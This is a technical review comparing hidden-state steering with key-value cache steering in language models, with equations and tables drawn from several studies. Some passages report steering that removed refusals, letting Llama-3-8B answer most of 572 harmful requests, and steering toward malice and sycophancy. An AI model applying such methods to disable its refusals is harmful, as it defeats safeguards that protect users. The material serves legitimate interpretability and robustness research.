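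Value edits leave the attention weights in their own layer unchanged, but they can still redirect attention in later layers by changing the hidden states from which the model computes queries and keys. They can also reduce accuracy without changing attention. In Pustovit's experiment with stored passages, later tokens might have attended to the right facts but received altered values from them. Measuring the focus tokens' share of attention with and without value steering would help to distinguish these explanations. If accuracy falls while the share stays about the same, the altered values themselves are a more likely cause than redirected attention.

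## How hidden-state steering acts through the cache

Steering a prompt's hidden states changes the keys and values that the model caches for the prompt, and later tokens can access the prompt only through this cache. Steering only the prompt therefore has the same effect on the reply as a particular edit to the cache, except that the last prompt token's hidden state also directly produces the first token of the reply.

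### The cache edit that a steered prompt makes

Suppose the software adds $c\,s$ to some prompt tokens as they enter layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, and adds nothing after prefill. Compare the resulting cache with the cache from an unsteered run on the same prompt. The entries at layers 1 to 15 are identical. At each layer $m$ from 16 upwards, the entries of token $j$ differ by

$$E^k_{m,j}=\tilde k_{m,j}-k_{m,j},\qquad E^v_{m,j}=\tilde v_{m,j}-v_{m,j}.$$

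Adding the differences between the steered and unsteered caches to the unsteered cache reproduces the steered cache exactly. Since the weights are also the same, both runs compute the same probabilities after any given next token. The edit must also cover prompt tokens after a steered token, because they attended to it during prefill and their cache entries changed as a result.

At layer 16, the value part of the edit is

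$$E^v_{16,j}=\left(\frac{\rho_j}{\tilde\rho_j}-1\right)v_{16,j}+\frac{c}{\tilde\rho_j}\,W_V s',$$

where $\rho_j$ and $\tilde\rho_j$ are again the root mean squares of the token's state before and after the addition. In the earlier example, a strength of 1 raised the root mean square from 1 to 1.5. The equivalent edit then removes a third of the original value and adds two thirds of $W_V s'$. It depends on the token's own value and on the size of its state, and at higher layers it also depends on how the model responds to the addition. Cache steering as Belitsky and colleagues practise it adds the same tensors for every prompt, so it can only approximate this edit.

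The first generated word is an exception because the model computes its probabilities during prefill, before a cache edit can take effect. If the experimenter steers only earlier tokens, the software can edit their cache entries before running the last prompt token, and the result matches hidden-state steering exactly. If the experimenter steers the last token too, the match also requires taking the first generated word from the steered run.

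The argument relies on keys and values being fixed functions of the hidden states. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, checked this in six models with up to 4 billion parameters by recomputing every layer's keys and values from the hidden states entering that layer. In layers with ordinary attention, the results matched the cache bit for bit. The only mismatch was in the keys of Gemma 3's sliding-window layers, where tokens attend only to recent text and the rotation depends on a token's position within the window. All six models also generated the same 30 tokens with and without a cache. The architecture guarantees most of these results, so the tests mainly confirm that real software follows the equations. A token's hidden state at a low layer is not enough to recover its cache entries at higher layers, because the layers in between also use the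 states of earlier tokens.

After cache steering, an edited entry no longer matches the hidden state it came from. Qasim and colleagues propose saving memory by discarding old cache entries and recomputing them from stored hidden states when needed. A server that did this to an edited entry would restore the original key and value, undoing the steering.

### Why most cache edits have no hidden-state equivalent

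However, adding a vector to a token's hidden state can't reproduce every cache edit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a cache edit can set 2,048 numbers per token at each of 32 layers, or 65,536 in all, while a vector added to the token's hidden state has 4,096. Matching a chosen key and value at one layer imposes 2,048 conditions, which use half of the vector's dimensions. Matching a second layer would use the other half, leaving none for the remaining 30 layers.

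Pustovit edited the values in only the middle third of the layers. A single vector added to the hidden state at the start of that third would also change the keys there, and would change both keys and values in the layers above, through the last one.

Using a different vector at every layer would remove most of this limit. The experimenter would control 131,072 numbers per token, twice as many as in the cache edit, and could in principle choose each vector to cancel the unwanted effects of the vectors at earlier layers. Normalisation would still limit how large the resulting keys and values can get. The extra freedom of a cache edit also has a drawback in practice, because researchers have to estimate 65,536 numbers from the same set of prompt pairs.

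If hidden-state steering continues during the reply, it also directly changes each new token's query, its input to the feed-forward blocks and the final state that determines the next word. Editing earlier cache entries can affect these only indirectly, through attention.

### What a prompt's cache can carry

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) measured how much of a behaviour the cache carries, using fine-tuned models instead of steering vectors. They fine-tuned versions of three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 12 tasks. The tasks taught either habits, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, or skills, such as extracting records in JSON format. Each original model then generated replies from the cache of a fine-tuned version.

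When the original model used a fine-tuned model's prompt cache, it picked up most of that model's habits but generally not its skills. When a fine-tuned model used the original model's prompt cache, it mostly lost its habits and kept its skills. Loos and Eberle suggest that light fine-tuning may act like learned steering written into the prompt's cache, which activates behaviour the original model can already produce. If so, cache steering should work better for eliciting such behaviour than for teaching a new skill. However, the pattern partly depends on the training. Models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on their own caches.

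Their experiment also separates the effect of the last prompt token's cached keys and values from the effect of the first word that token predicts. In one condition, they replaced the cache entries of every prompt token except the last. In another, they replaced the last entry too but still let the original model choose the first word. Changing that one entry substantially changed the results for traits such as sycophancy, so the token's cached keys and values affect the reply independently of the first word. This supports Belitsky and colleagues' decision to edit that token.

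### The route through values

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, tested which parts of a model carry the effect of a hidden-state vector. They measured one behaviour, refusal, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. For each model, they built a mean difference vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and added it at one layer to every token of the prompt and reply.

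Adding the vector made the models refuse at least 97 of 100 harmless requests, and subtracting it made them answer 80 to 85 of 100 harmful ones. The researchers then blocked the routes by which the vector could act, one at a time. To freeze attention, they ran each step without steering, saved the attention weights at every layer, and ran the step again with the vector added but the saved weights in place. They did the same for values. In two further tests, they subtracted only the vector itself, first from the input to the value matrices and then from the input to the feed-forward blocks.

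| What the test removed | Average loss of steering effect, in percentage points | Range over three models and two request sets |
|---|---|---|
| All changes in attention weights | 8.83 | 3 to 15 |
| All changes in values | 64.00 | 47 to 96 |
| The vector's direct effect on values | 47.00 | 17 to 86 |
| The vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks | 45.17 | 23 to 76 |

The average losses are about 10%, 72%, 53% and 51% of the full change that steering caused. They add up to more than 100% because the routes overlap. For example, a changed value also affects the feed-forward block that follows.

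Values clearly carried much more of the effect than attention weights did. The gap between values (64 points) and feed-forward blocks (45) is partly due to a difference between the tests. Freezing the values also removed changes that had built up through earlier steered layers, while the feed-forward test removed only the vector's direct effect. When only direct effects are counted, the figure for values falls to 47. Direct effects on values mattered more than those on feed-forward blocks in Gemma (48 points against 26) and less in Qwen (32 against 47), and the two were about equal in Llama.

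Cheng and colleagues isolate the direct effect on values with what they call the steering value vector. For attention head $h$, it is

$$u_h=W_O^h\,W_V^h\,s',$$

where $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix and $W_O^h$ is its part of the output matrix. When every token carries the steering vector, the direct contribution of head $h$ to the hidden state of token $i$ is

$$\left(\sum_{j\le i}\tilde a_{ij}\,\frac{c}{\tilde\rho_j}\right)u_h.$$

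The bracket is a single number, so the text affects only the length of this contribution. The contribution's direction depends only on the steering vector and the model's weights, so researchers can compute it without running a prompt.

Researchers can also compare $u_h$ with the vectors that the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. Cheng and colleagues trained a steering vector for Gemma that, when compared directly, matched unrelated fragments of text. After it had passed through one attention head, its closest matches included "prohibition" and "forbidding". The mean difference vector for Llama also became interpretable only after passing through an attention head. The researchers selected these words from each head's 20 closest matches, so the words illustrate what some heads contribute but don't measure it.

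Different steering vectors acted through mostly the same connections in the model. Cheng and colleagues compared the mean-difference vector with two trained vectors in Gemma and Llama. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but the sets of connections that carried their effects overlapped by about 90% or more. Around a tenth of the model's connections recovered 85% of the effect, and a set found for one vector also worked for the others. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. This helps explain Braun's finding that vectors with quite different directions can steer about equally well.

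The researchers could also set 85% to 96% of each vector's numbers to zero, depending on the model, and keep most of the effect. They chose which numbers to keep by estimating how much each contributed to the change in output.

### Why attention weights mattered so little

Part of the small loss from freezing attention follows from steering every token. Ignore RoPE and normalisation for a moment, and suppose steering adds $\delta_q$ to each query and $\delta_k$ to each key. The product that determines the attention score becomes

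$$(q+\delta_q)\cdot(k_j+\delta_k)=q\cdot k_j+\delta_q\cdot k_j+(q+\delta_q)\cdot\delta_k.$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so the softmax cancels it, and the shared change in the keys has no effect on the attention weights. Only the middle term, which Luo and colleagues used when they steered queries directly, can change the weights. In a real model the cancellation is imperfect, because RoPE rotates the added key by a different angle at each position and normalisation scales it differently for each token.

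Steering every token also makes the effect of the shifted values depend less on attention. If every value shifts by 0.6, the head's output shifts by 0.6 however the head divides its attention, whereas a shift in a single value is multiplied by that token's attention weight.

Cache steering usually edits one token, so neither simplification applies, and the 8.83-point figure doesn't show that attention is unimportant for cache steering. The finding that values carry most of what passes through attention fits with the success of value-only edits. But because Cheng and colleagues steered the prompt and the reply together, their results don't show how much of the effect came from the prompt's cached values. Freezing only the prompt's values would measure that share.

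### How an added prompt token can be matched

An instruction in the prompt acts on the reply through the same cache. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this effect by running the same reply with and without the instruction in the prompt, then subtracting the hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic strongly changed the states of some reply tokens and barely affected others. This variation would be expected if the effect arrives through attention, because each token's query determines how much attention the instruction receives. Adding a vector at constant strength to every token doesn't reproduce this variation.

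They therefore trained a steering method whose strength depends on each token's state:

$$h_i\leftarrow h_i+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h_i+b)\,z.$$

$z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ is an overall strength, and training adjusts $w$, $b$ and $z$ to imitate the effect of the instruction. The best versions outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on two of them.

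Zhu and Zhu approached the same connection from the other side. Their theorem about replacing an added token in one attention head also gives the shift that the existing token needs. Let $h_n$ be the state of the last prompt token, $h_p$ the state of the token to be replaced, and $q$ the query of a later token. Let $w$ now stand for the share of attention that the added token would receive out of the total for the two. The required shift is

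$$r=w\,(h_p-h_n)+\beta z,\qquad \beta=\frac{-\sqrt d\,\log(1-w)-w\,q\cdot W_K(h_p-h_n)}{q\cdot W_K z},$$

where $z$ is now a direction that changes the key but not the value, so $W_V z=0$ and $q\cdot W_K z\neq 0$.

The first part of $r$ moves the token's value to the weighted average of the two original values. The second part raises its attention score until the token receives as much attention as the two original tokens combined. In the earlier example, the two tokens have equal scores, so $w$ is 0.5. The first part therefore moves the state halfway from $h_n$ to $h_p$, and the second raises the score from 1 to 1.69.

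A suitable $z$ is easy to find for one head. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head's value matrix reduces 4,096 dimensions to 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged. The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive. It leaves out RoPE and normalisation, and it covers a single layer with everything else fixed, so it doesn't show that a steered run can match a prompted one from start to finish.

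Matching several heads at once is also harder than matching one. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each stored value, but each head would generally need a different average of the two original values.

Zhu and Zhu also identify later queries that preserve the match. For one added token, the query can change in any direction perpendicular to two particular directions, which leaves at least 126 of a head's 128 dimensions free. Steering more tokens can add more directions to avoid, as a longer prompt does.

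They tested this geometry in OLMo 3 7B with its normalisation and positional encoding in place. Using four prompt tokens, they fitted a shift to match the attention output for one query, then changed the query. The error was very small for the original query and grew as the query moved in the sensitive directions. In separate tests, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt or steered tokens.

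### Steering briefly at the start

Zhu and Zhu then tested whether ordinary steering vectors need to act throughout a reply. Their method, Prefix Steering, adds a vector to the last prompt token and sometimes to the first few reply tokens, then stops. They used mean difference vectors instead of the shifts in the theorem, which depend on a particular prompt and query. In OLMo 3 7B, the mean difference vectors had positive cosine similarity with those shifts but were only partly aligned with them. The theorem therefore motivated the experiments, but they do not test it directly.

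They steered two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and two OLMo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks. Three were to refuse harmful requests, to write positively and to write politely. The other two were to give the final answer to a maths problem either inside a LaTeX box or in plain text. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the first three tasks and with accuracy on the maths problems for the last two.

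For each task, they compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole reply. They tried simple addition and COAST, which rotates the hidden state to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the state's length. On a separate set of 50 examples, they selected the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the model's general ability.

Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of steering the whole reply, and it generally preserved more of the model's ability. Five tokens tended to give stronger control than one but reduced ability somewhat more. Brief steering was often the better compromise between control and ability, although steering the whole reply gave the strongest control in some settings. In OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short prefix also compared well with methods that reduce the steering strength gradually or adapt it to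 each token.

Prompting worked well for positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, so an instruction to use plain text has to override that tendency.

The search for the best strength was coarse. For addition, each of the four candidate strengths was ten times the previous one, so whole-reply steering might have done better at a setting between them. This matters because longer steering usually needs a lower strength. To estimate the strength at which steering one token $j$ has the same effect on an attention head as steering a set $S$ of tokens at strength $c$, Zhu and Zhu derive

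$$c_j=c\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S}a_i}{a_j},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention that token $i$ receives before steering. Suppose the set contains 128 tokens and $c$ is 0.1. If all of them receive equal attention, the single token needs a strength of 12.8. If the single token receives ten times as much attention as each of the others, it needs only about 1.4.

The formula matches the values but ignores the effect of steering on the keys, so its error grows with the change in attention scores. Among the strengths tested in OLMo 3 7B, the predicted one most closely matched the attention output produced by steering 128 tokens. That strength isn't necessarily the best for behaviour, because a closer match to whole-reply steering may also reproduce its damage. A large addition to the last prompt token also directly affects the first word of the reply, although short replies tolerated much stronger steering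 at that token than across the whole prompt.

### Altered states or altered text

Prefix Steering changes the last prompt token, so it affects both that token's cache entries and the first generated word. In one example, steering that token made OLMo 3 7B begin with "Sorry", and the model went on to refuse after the steering had stopped. Zhu and Zhu say their results do not show whether the altered states or the generated text sustained the behaviour. Loos and Eberle's method for the last token would help separate the two, because it keeps the steered cache entries but takes the first word from the unsteered model.

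Two results in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) suggest that both routes can matter. With the first word of the reply fixed and no hidden states changed, Llama-3-8B answered 93% of 572 harmful requests, compared with 4% normally and 99% under continuous steering. A single word can therefore account for a large change in refusal. But in a version of the model trained to resist changes to its internal states, fixing the first word had no effect, while steering still produced answers to 91%. Any reply without a standard refusal phrase counted as an answer, so these figures may overstate how many replies were useful.

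### States that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state is almost never exactly one that some other prompt would have produced, even if steering can imitate part of what a prompt does.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Each prompt produces one hidden state per token at a given layer, so the states that prompts can produce are isolated points in a space of 4,096 continuous dimensions. Adding a nonzero vector to one of these states produces a state that a prompt could also produce only if the result exactly equals another of these points.

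Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered state almost never matches the state from some other prompt. Their proof uses the squared distance between the two states. For fixed prompts, this distance is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They rule out the first possibility by constructing one set of weights for which the distance isn't zero. An earlier result about training extends the conclusion from randomly initialised models to trained ones.

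The proof covers random vectors and mean difference vectors built from at least two prompts on each side. An experimenter could choose a vector that makes a steered state match a natural one at a particular token, but with continued steering, the states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof about prompts concerns the complete hidden state, so it doesn't contradict the theorem about matching an added prompt token, which concerns the output of one attention head. Many different hidden states can give the same head output because the value matrix discards most of their dimensions.

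Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using ten prompts for a refusal vector and ten for an evil-persona vector. At each position, the search tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting state with the target. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but for steered states it found no match even at the first token. The tokens nearest to the steered states usually spelled out the original prompt, which produced the unsteered reply.

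That search covered only prompts of the same length. In another test, the researchers put up to 64 examples of harmful questions and answers before the request. With 32 or more examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its hidden states moved further from the steered states as the number of examples grew.

The proof rules out prompts that exactly reproduce a steered hidden state, which is a narrower claim than that no prompt can produce steered behaviour. It applies equally to a vector a billionth of the usual length, which would be very unlikely to change any word of the reply. It doesn't rule out prompts that produce nearby states, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. The proof also treats hidden states as continuous, whereas real models store them with limited precision. The search results held in a model compressed to 4-bit weights, but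 the proof doesn't cover that case.

Researchers still need to be careful when drawing conclusions about prompts from steering experiments. When an experimenter makes a model stop refusing by adding a vector to its internal states, the result doesn't show that a user could do the same with text, or that a prompt that does so works through the same direction. For example, the model trained to resist internal changes remained vulnerable to steering but not to the first-word method. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting vulnerability to prompts and vulnerability to internal changes separately.

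The same caution should apply to cache steering. Prompts can produce only finitely many sets of keys and values, and an arbitrary edit is unlikely to match one exactly. Cache steering can also create combinations of keys and values, within a layer or across layers, that no single hidden-state vector would produce.

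## What the comparisons show about when each approach works

Belitsky and colleagues compared the two methods directly, using each to make models reason step by step before answering. They tested six models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks: ARC-Challenge, GSM8K (maths problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and PIQA (choosing the more sensible way to do a physical task). Each model answered unsteered, with "Let's think step by step" added to the prompt, with hidden-state steering, with cache steering, and with both cache steering and the added sentence. The models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most likely next token.

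### Accuracy on the four benchmarks

These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six models:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompt | Hidden-state steering | Cache steering | Cache steering and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 59.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 62.6 | 62.0 |
| GSM8K | 49.1 | 50.9 | 49.6 | 49.1 | 51.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 55.8 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| PIQA | 65.9 | 68.2 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 69.1 |
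| All four | 57.7 | 59.1 | 57.9 | 59.0 | 59.8 |

Cache steering beat hidden-state steering in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark, typically by one or two points. It beat the unsteered model in 20 and the prompt in 13, although the prompt was just as accurate on average. Adding cache steering to the prompt raised accuracy in 18 combinations, so the two partly complement each other.

On GSM8K, cache steering beat hidden-state steering in only three of the six models and barely changed the average. The largest gap between the two methods in the results favours hidden-state steering, which raised Qwen2-0.5B's GSM8K accuracy from 17.4% to 23.8%, close to the 24.9% reached by prompting. Cache steering raised it to only 18.0%.

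Belitsky and colleagues also compared cache steering with the unsteered model when sampling each token from the model's probabilities, using five runs for each. Cache steering did better in 14 of the 24 combinations. On GSM8K, the unsteered model did better in five of the six combinations, but always by less than a point.

Many of these differences amount to a small number of questions. For example, the gain for Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge, from 53.7% to 55.0%, is 16 questions out of 1,172. The number of combinations of model and question set that differ in the same direction is better evidence than any single result, but the combinations are not independent because they share six models and four sets of questions.

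A further experiment tested cache steering on Llama-3.1-70B but did not test hidden-state steering. Cache steering raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.5% on ARC-Challenge, from 40.4% to 45.0% on GPQA Diamond, and from 66.2% to 73.6% on part of MATH, a set of competition problems. The gain on GPQA Diamond is nine of 198 questions, and the prompt produced the same gain. On MATH, the prompt lowered accuracy to 62.7%, and combining it with cache steering gave only 65.0%.

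Belitsky and colleagues take the gains on the two harder benchmarks as a sign that cache steering may work better in larger models. But they did not test the smaller models on those benchmarks, so the difference could be due to the questions rather than model size. On ARC-Challenge, which both experiments used, the large model had little room to improve.

### The hidden-state arm

Hidden-state steering beat the unsteered model in only 11 of the 24 combinations, so poor settings may partly explain why it did worse than cache steering. For hidden-state steering, Belitsky and colleagues tried three strengths (0.5, 1 and 3) at three to seven middle layers, one layer at a time, and always used 200 pairs with five examples each. For cache steering, they also adjusted the numbers of pairs and examples for each model and benchmark.

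Meaningless text was especially common with hidden-state steering. The search tried only three strengths, so it could easily have jumped from one that was too weak to one that was too strong. A finer search, with the same number of settings for both methods, would show how much of the gap is due to tuning.

The methods also changed different numbers of layers. Cache steering edited every layer, and hidden-state steering changed one. Heyman and Vandeputte provide evidence of how much this can matter. They steered three models towards malice, sycophancy and making things up, and had a judge score how strongly the replies showed each trait. These are the average scores, out of 100, with each method's strength adjusted so that its replies were as coherent as those produced by a prompt asking for the trait:

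| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, every layer, strength varying by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Steering at all layers instead of one made a larger difference than letting the strength vary by token. In the reasoning experiments, hidden-state steering used the weakest of these designs, a mean difference added at one layer. The result for all layers doesn't carry over directly to untrained mean differences, because Heyman and Vandeputte trained the vectors for all layers together, which can keep their combined effect from overshooting.

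Two more experiments would separate the effect of the number of layers edited from the effect of editing the cache rather than the hidden states. One would edit the cache at a single layer. The other would add a weak hidden-state vector at every layer, but only to the last prompt token. The second experiment would also remove another difference between the methods, because the hidden-state vectors were added to every generated token. Zhu and Zhu found that stopping after one or five tokens often preserves more of a model's ability.

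Later papers have mostly tested related methods instead of repeating this comparison. *DISCO* adds separate vectors to queries and values. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, it outperformed several steering-vector methods, beating the next best by up to 19.1%. The paper attributes this advantage to controlling queries and values separately, whereas one alternative, adding a vector to the input of the attention heads, changes both together in a fixed way. The result supports steering values, but it is weaker evidence for editing the cache once, because *DISCO* also steers queries, which the cache doesn't hold.

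### Longer replies

Cache steering made most replies much longer. These are the average numbers of generated tokens over the six models, with the change in accuracy that cache steering produced:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Prompt | Cache steering | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 121 | 190 | 304 | +2.6 |
| GSM8K | 174 | 191 | 181 | +0.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65 | 146 | 299 | +1.0 |
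| PIQA | 119 | 201 | 364 | +1.6 |

Average output length more than doubled in four of the six models. On GSM8K, neither length nor accuracy changed much, probably because the models already write out their working on such problems, as Belitsky and colleagues suggest.

The steering was meant to produce longer replies, since a model that writes out its working has more steps in which to reach the answer. It is uncertain whether the content of the vector matters for accuracy. SmolLM2-360M, the smallest model, normally answered ARC-Challenge questions in 22 tokens, which leaves little room for working, so any change that made it write more might have helped.

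But making replies longer does not always make them more accurate. With steering, Llama-3.2-1B's replies on PIQA grew from 142 tokens to 449, while accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.8%. In one ARC-Challenge example, the same model correctly answered without steering that windshield wipers made driving in bad weather safer. With steering, it began with visibility, then argued that wipers saved drivers from stopping and starting, and finally chose the answer that they kept people from driving too fast.

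Researchers could test the effect of length alone by preventing the unsteered model from ending its reply until it had written as many tokens as the steered one. They could also prompt it for a long answer without reasoning. If either method matched cache steering, the gain would not require the vector's reasoning content. The published figures don't allow such a comparison with hidden-state steering because they omit the length of its replies.

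### The extra token and the missing random edit

The neutral token that cache steering adds to the prompt could also affect accuracy. Belitsky and colleagues describe this step for cache steering but not for the other conditions. Running cache steering with both strengths set to zero would test this, because it would keep the token and remove the steering.

The paper tested value strengths from 1 to 10, but not zero, in Llama-3.2-1B on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy peaked at about 55.0% at a strength of 6 and fell below 52% beyond 8, worse than the unsteered model. The paper concludes that the method is robust, and accuracy did not collapse at any of these strengths. However, the difference between the best and worst strengths was larger than the 1.4-point gain in the main experiment.

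The main text and appendices report no random-vector control, so the accuracy results can't show whether the improvement depended on a vector built from reasoning or whether another edit of the same size would have worked as well.

### Steering the form of the reasoning

The experiment on reasoning styles gives better evidence that the content of the vector matters. Belitsky and colleagues took 20 ARC-Challenge questions, wrote solutions to each in five styles, and built one vector per style. They then steered SmolLM2-360M on 20 new questions, and the replies had the intended form in 19 cases for numbered steps, 19 for a chain of causes and 18 for an analogy.

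The other two styles worked less well. Only seven replies stated a strategy and then carried it out, and only three followed a format with labelled premises and inferences. An appendix gives somewhat different rates, about half for the strategy style and one in ten for the labelled format. The researchers suspect that the steering strength was too high for the strategy style and that the model had rarely seen the labelled format in training.

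This test has no unsteered or prompted condition, and 20 questions per style is a small sample. But the five vectors partly serve as controls for one another, because they were added to the same model by the same procedure, with the same extra token, and produced different kinds of text. A general disturbance of the cache would not make replies open with an analogy under one vector and with numbered steps under another.

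### Compared with a plain instruction

In the tests of personality traits, a prompt scored two to three times as high as the usual mean-difference vector. Matching the prompt required trained vectors at every layer. Prompting also beat the mean-difference vector on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which models must work a given concept into their answers. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance. Bao and colleagues report that in Gemma 2 9B, a prompt scored 1.075 and a mean-difference vector 0.322.

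Training closed most of that gap. Vectors that Bao and colleagues trained for four prompt tokens scored 0.905 in the same model and slightly beat the prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-32B. Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, which varies the steering strength by token at every layer, scored 1.120 in Gemma 2 9B. It also beat the prompt in Gemma 2 2B, 0.871 to 0.731, but made that model's answers noticeably less relevant to the question.

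Formatting instructions favoured the prompt more clearly. Heyman and Vandeputte used part of IFEval to test instructions about layout in four models:

| Method | Phi-3-mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 29.0% | 39.1% | 19.8% | 30.8% |
| Trained vectors, every layer, strength varying by token | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |
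| Instruction and trained vector at one layer | 89.8% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 93.1% |

Part of the prompt's advantage comes from instructions that include a specific detail, such as the number of sections a reply should have. A single vector for "several sections" cannot specify whether there should be two or three. Heyman and Vandeputte also note that their method handles single instructions, so it can't yet replace a full system prompt.

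Combining the prompt with steering worked best in all four models, but it lowered coherence by 0.2 to 6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the prompt alone. Adding cache steering to the prompt also usually helped with reasoning.

Prompts also did less damage to other abilities. Bao and colleagues steered models towards unrelated concepts while they solved maths problems from a short version of GSM8K:

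| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| Trained vector on four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
| Trained vector on every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |

Asking a model to mention an unrelated subject makes maths harder, however the request is delivered, so some loss in performance was to be expected. Steering every token caused a much larger loss, most of which is due to the method rather than the request. Leaving the reply's tokens unsteered avoided most of this larger loss, but not all.

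The prompt loses its advantage when other text contradicts it. Bao and colleagues rewrote user requests to tell the model to avoid the concept. Prompting then held up worst, and adding vectors at every token held up best.

Zeng and colleagues found the same weakness when a system instruction conflicted with a user's message. Adding a sentence telling the model to always follow the system instruction raised compliance to between 9% and 32%, depending on the model and the complexity of the instruction. With V-Steer, compliance was 70% to 92% on the same prompts.

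They also gave models two conflicting requests, one attributed to someone with more authority, such as a chief executive, and one to an intern. The models followed the more authoritative request in 31% to 61% of cases, but in only 8% to 23% when V-Steer favoured the intern's. V-Steer can therefore increase the influence of whichever text the operator selects, including text the model would normally give less weight.

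### Cost per token and cost per reply

On one H100 GPU, Belitsky and colleagues measured about 10 milliseconds per token for both the unsteered model and cache steering, and about 15 for hidden-state steering. The gap widened when they processed 16 requests at once. Most of the extra time probably comes from the general-purpose Python library they used for hidden-state steering, because adding one vector takes only a few thousand additions, which is negligible compared with the rest of the model's computation.

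Hidden-state steering also adds little computation when it stops early. Bao and colleagues calculate that steering only a few prompt tokens reduces its computational overhead by a factor of 37 compared with steering every token. The saving comes from steering once, which both hidden-state and cache steering can do.

The time for a whole reply also depends on its length. At 10 milliseconds per token, an average unsteered reply in the reasoning experiments would take 1.2 seconds, a prompted one 1.8 and a cache-steered one 2.9. Cache steering adds almost no time per token, but its replies here were over 100 tokens longer on average than prompted ones, for the same average accuracy.

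Liu and colleagues observed the same effect with Memory Inception, which adds entries to the cache without changing existing ones. On 234 applied mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B generated 51.5 tokens per second with the added entries, 51.4 with no guidance and 46.4 with the guidance in the prompt. The run with added entries still took longer than the run with the prompt, 16.4 hours against 13.3, because the replies were longer.

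### Habits and knowledge

Steering suits habits and styles that the model can already produce. The results on reasoning styles fit Loos and Eberle's finding that a prompt's cache carries habits better than skills. But for a style that is easy to describe, an instruction is the better first choice. In Pustovit's tests on defensive code, the best value edits produced less than half the improvement that text in the prompt did.

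A difference vector is a poor way to supply facts or detailed advice, because it adds the same shift whatever the question. Text can carry such content, and so can cache entries made from text. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B hints for solving university physics problems. It scored 73.9% without the hints, 75.4% with them in the prompt and 76.9% with them as added cache entries. The prompt worked better on the applied mathematics problems, where the model scored 61.0% without hints, 67.3% with them in the prompt and 63.8% with them as added cache entries. They did not try hidden-state steering on these tasks because there is no practical way to express a list of hints as a single vector.

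### Long replies and long conversations

The longest average reply length in the cache-steering experiments was 449 tokens, for one model on one benchmark. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about replies of several thousand tokens, over which the attention weight on a single edited entry would normally fall. Repeating the random-sampling runs with long tasks and measuring the behaviour in each part of the reply would show how long the effect lasts.

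In a conversation, steering has an advantage over an instruction given at the start. Liu and colleagues changed the requested style partway through 204 test conversations of 5, 16 or 24 turns. A judge model scored how well the later replies matched the new style, and they subtracted the score for the old one:

| Method | Qwen3-30B-A3B, all lengths | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 24 turns | Llama-3.1-8B, all lengths | Llama-3.1-8B, 24 turns |
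|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.438 | 0.344 | 1.178 | 0.964 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.526 | 0.497 | 1.554 | 1.380 |
| Added cache entries | 0.816 | 0.651 | 1.516 | 1.344 |

Both forms of steering changed the style more reliably than the prompt did, probably because earlier replies in the old style remained in the context and weakened the effect of the new instruction. In Llama, hidden-state steering did slightly better than the added entries, and its replies were also rated higher (7.34 against 7.00). Prompting produced the highest-rated replies in both models, so operators have to weigh a reliable change of style against the quality of the text.

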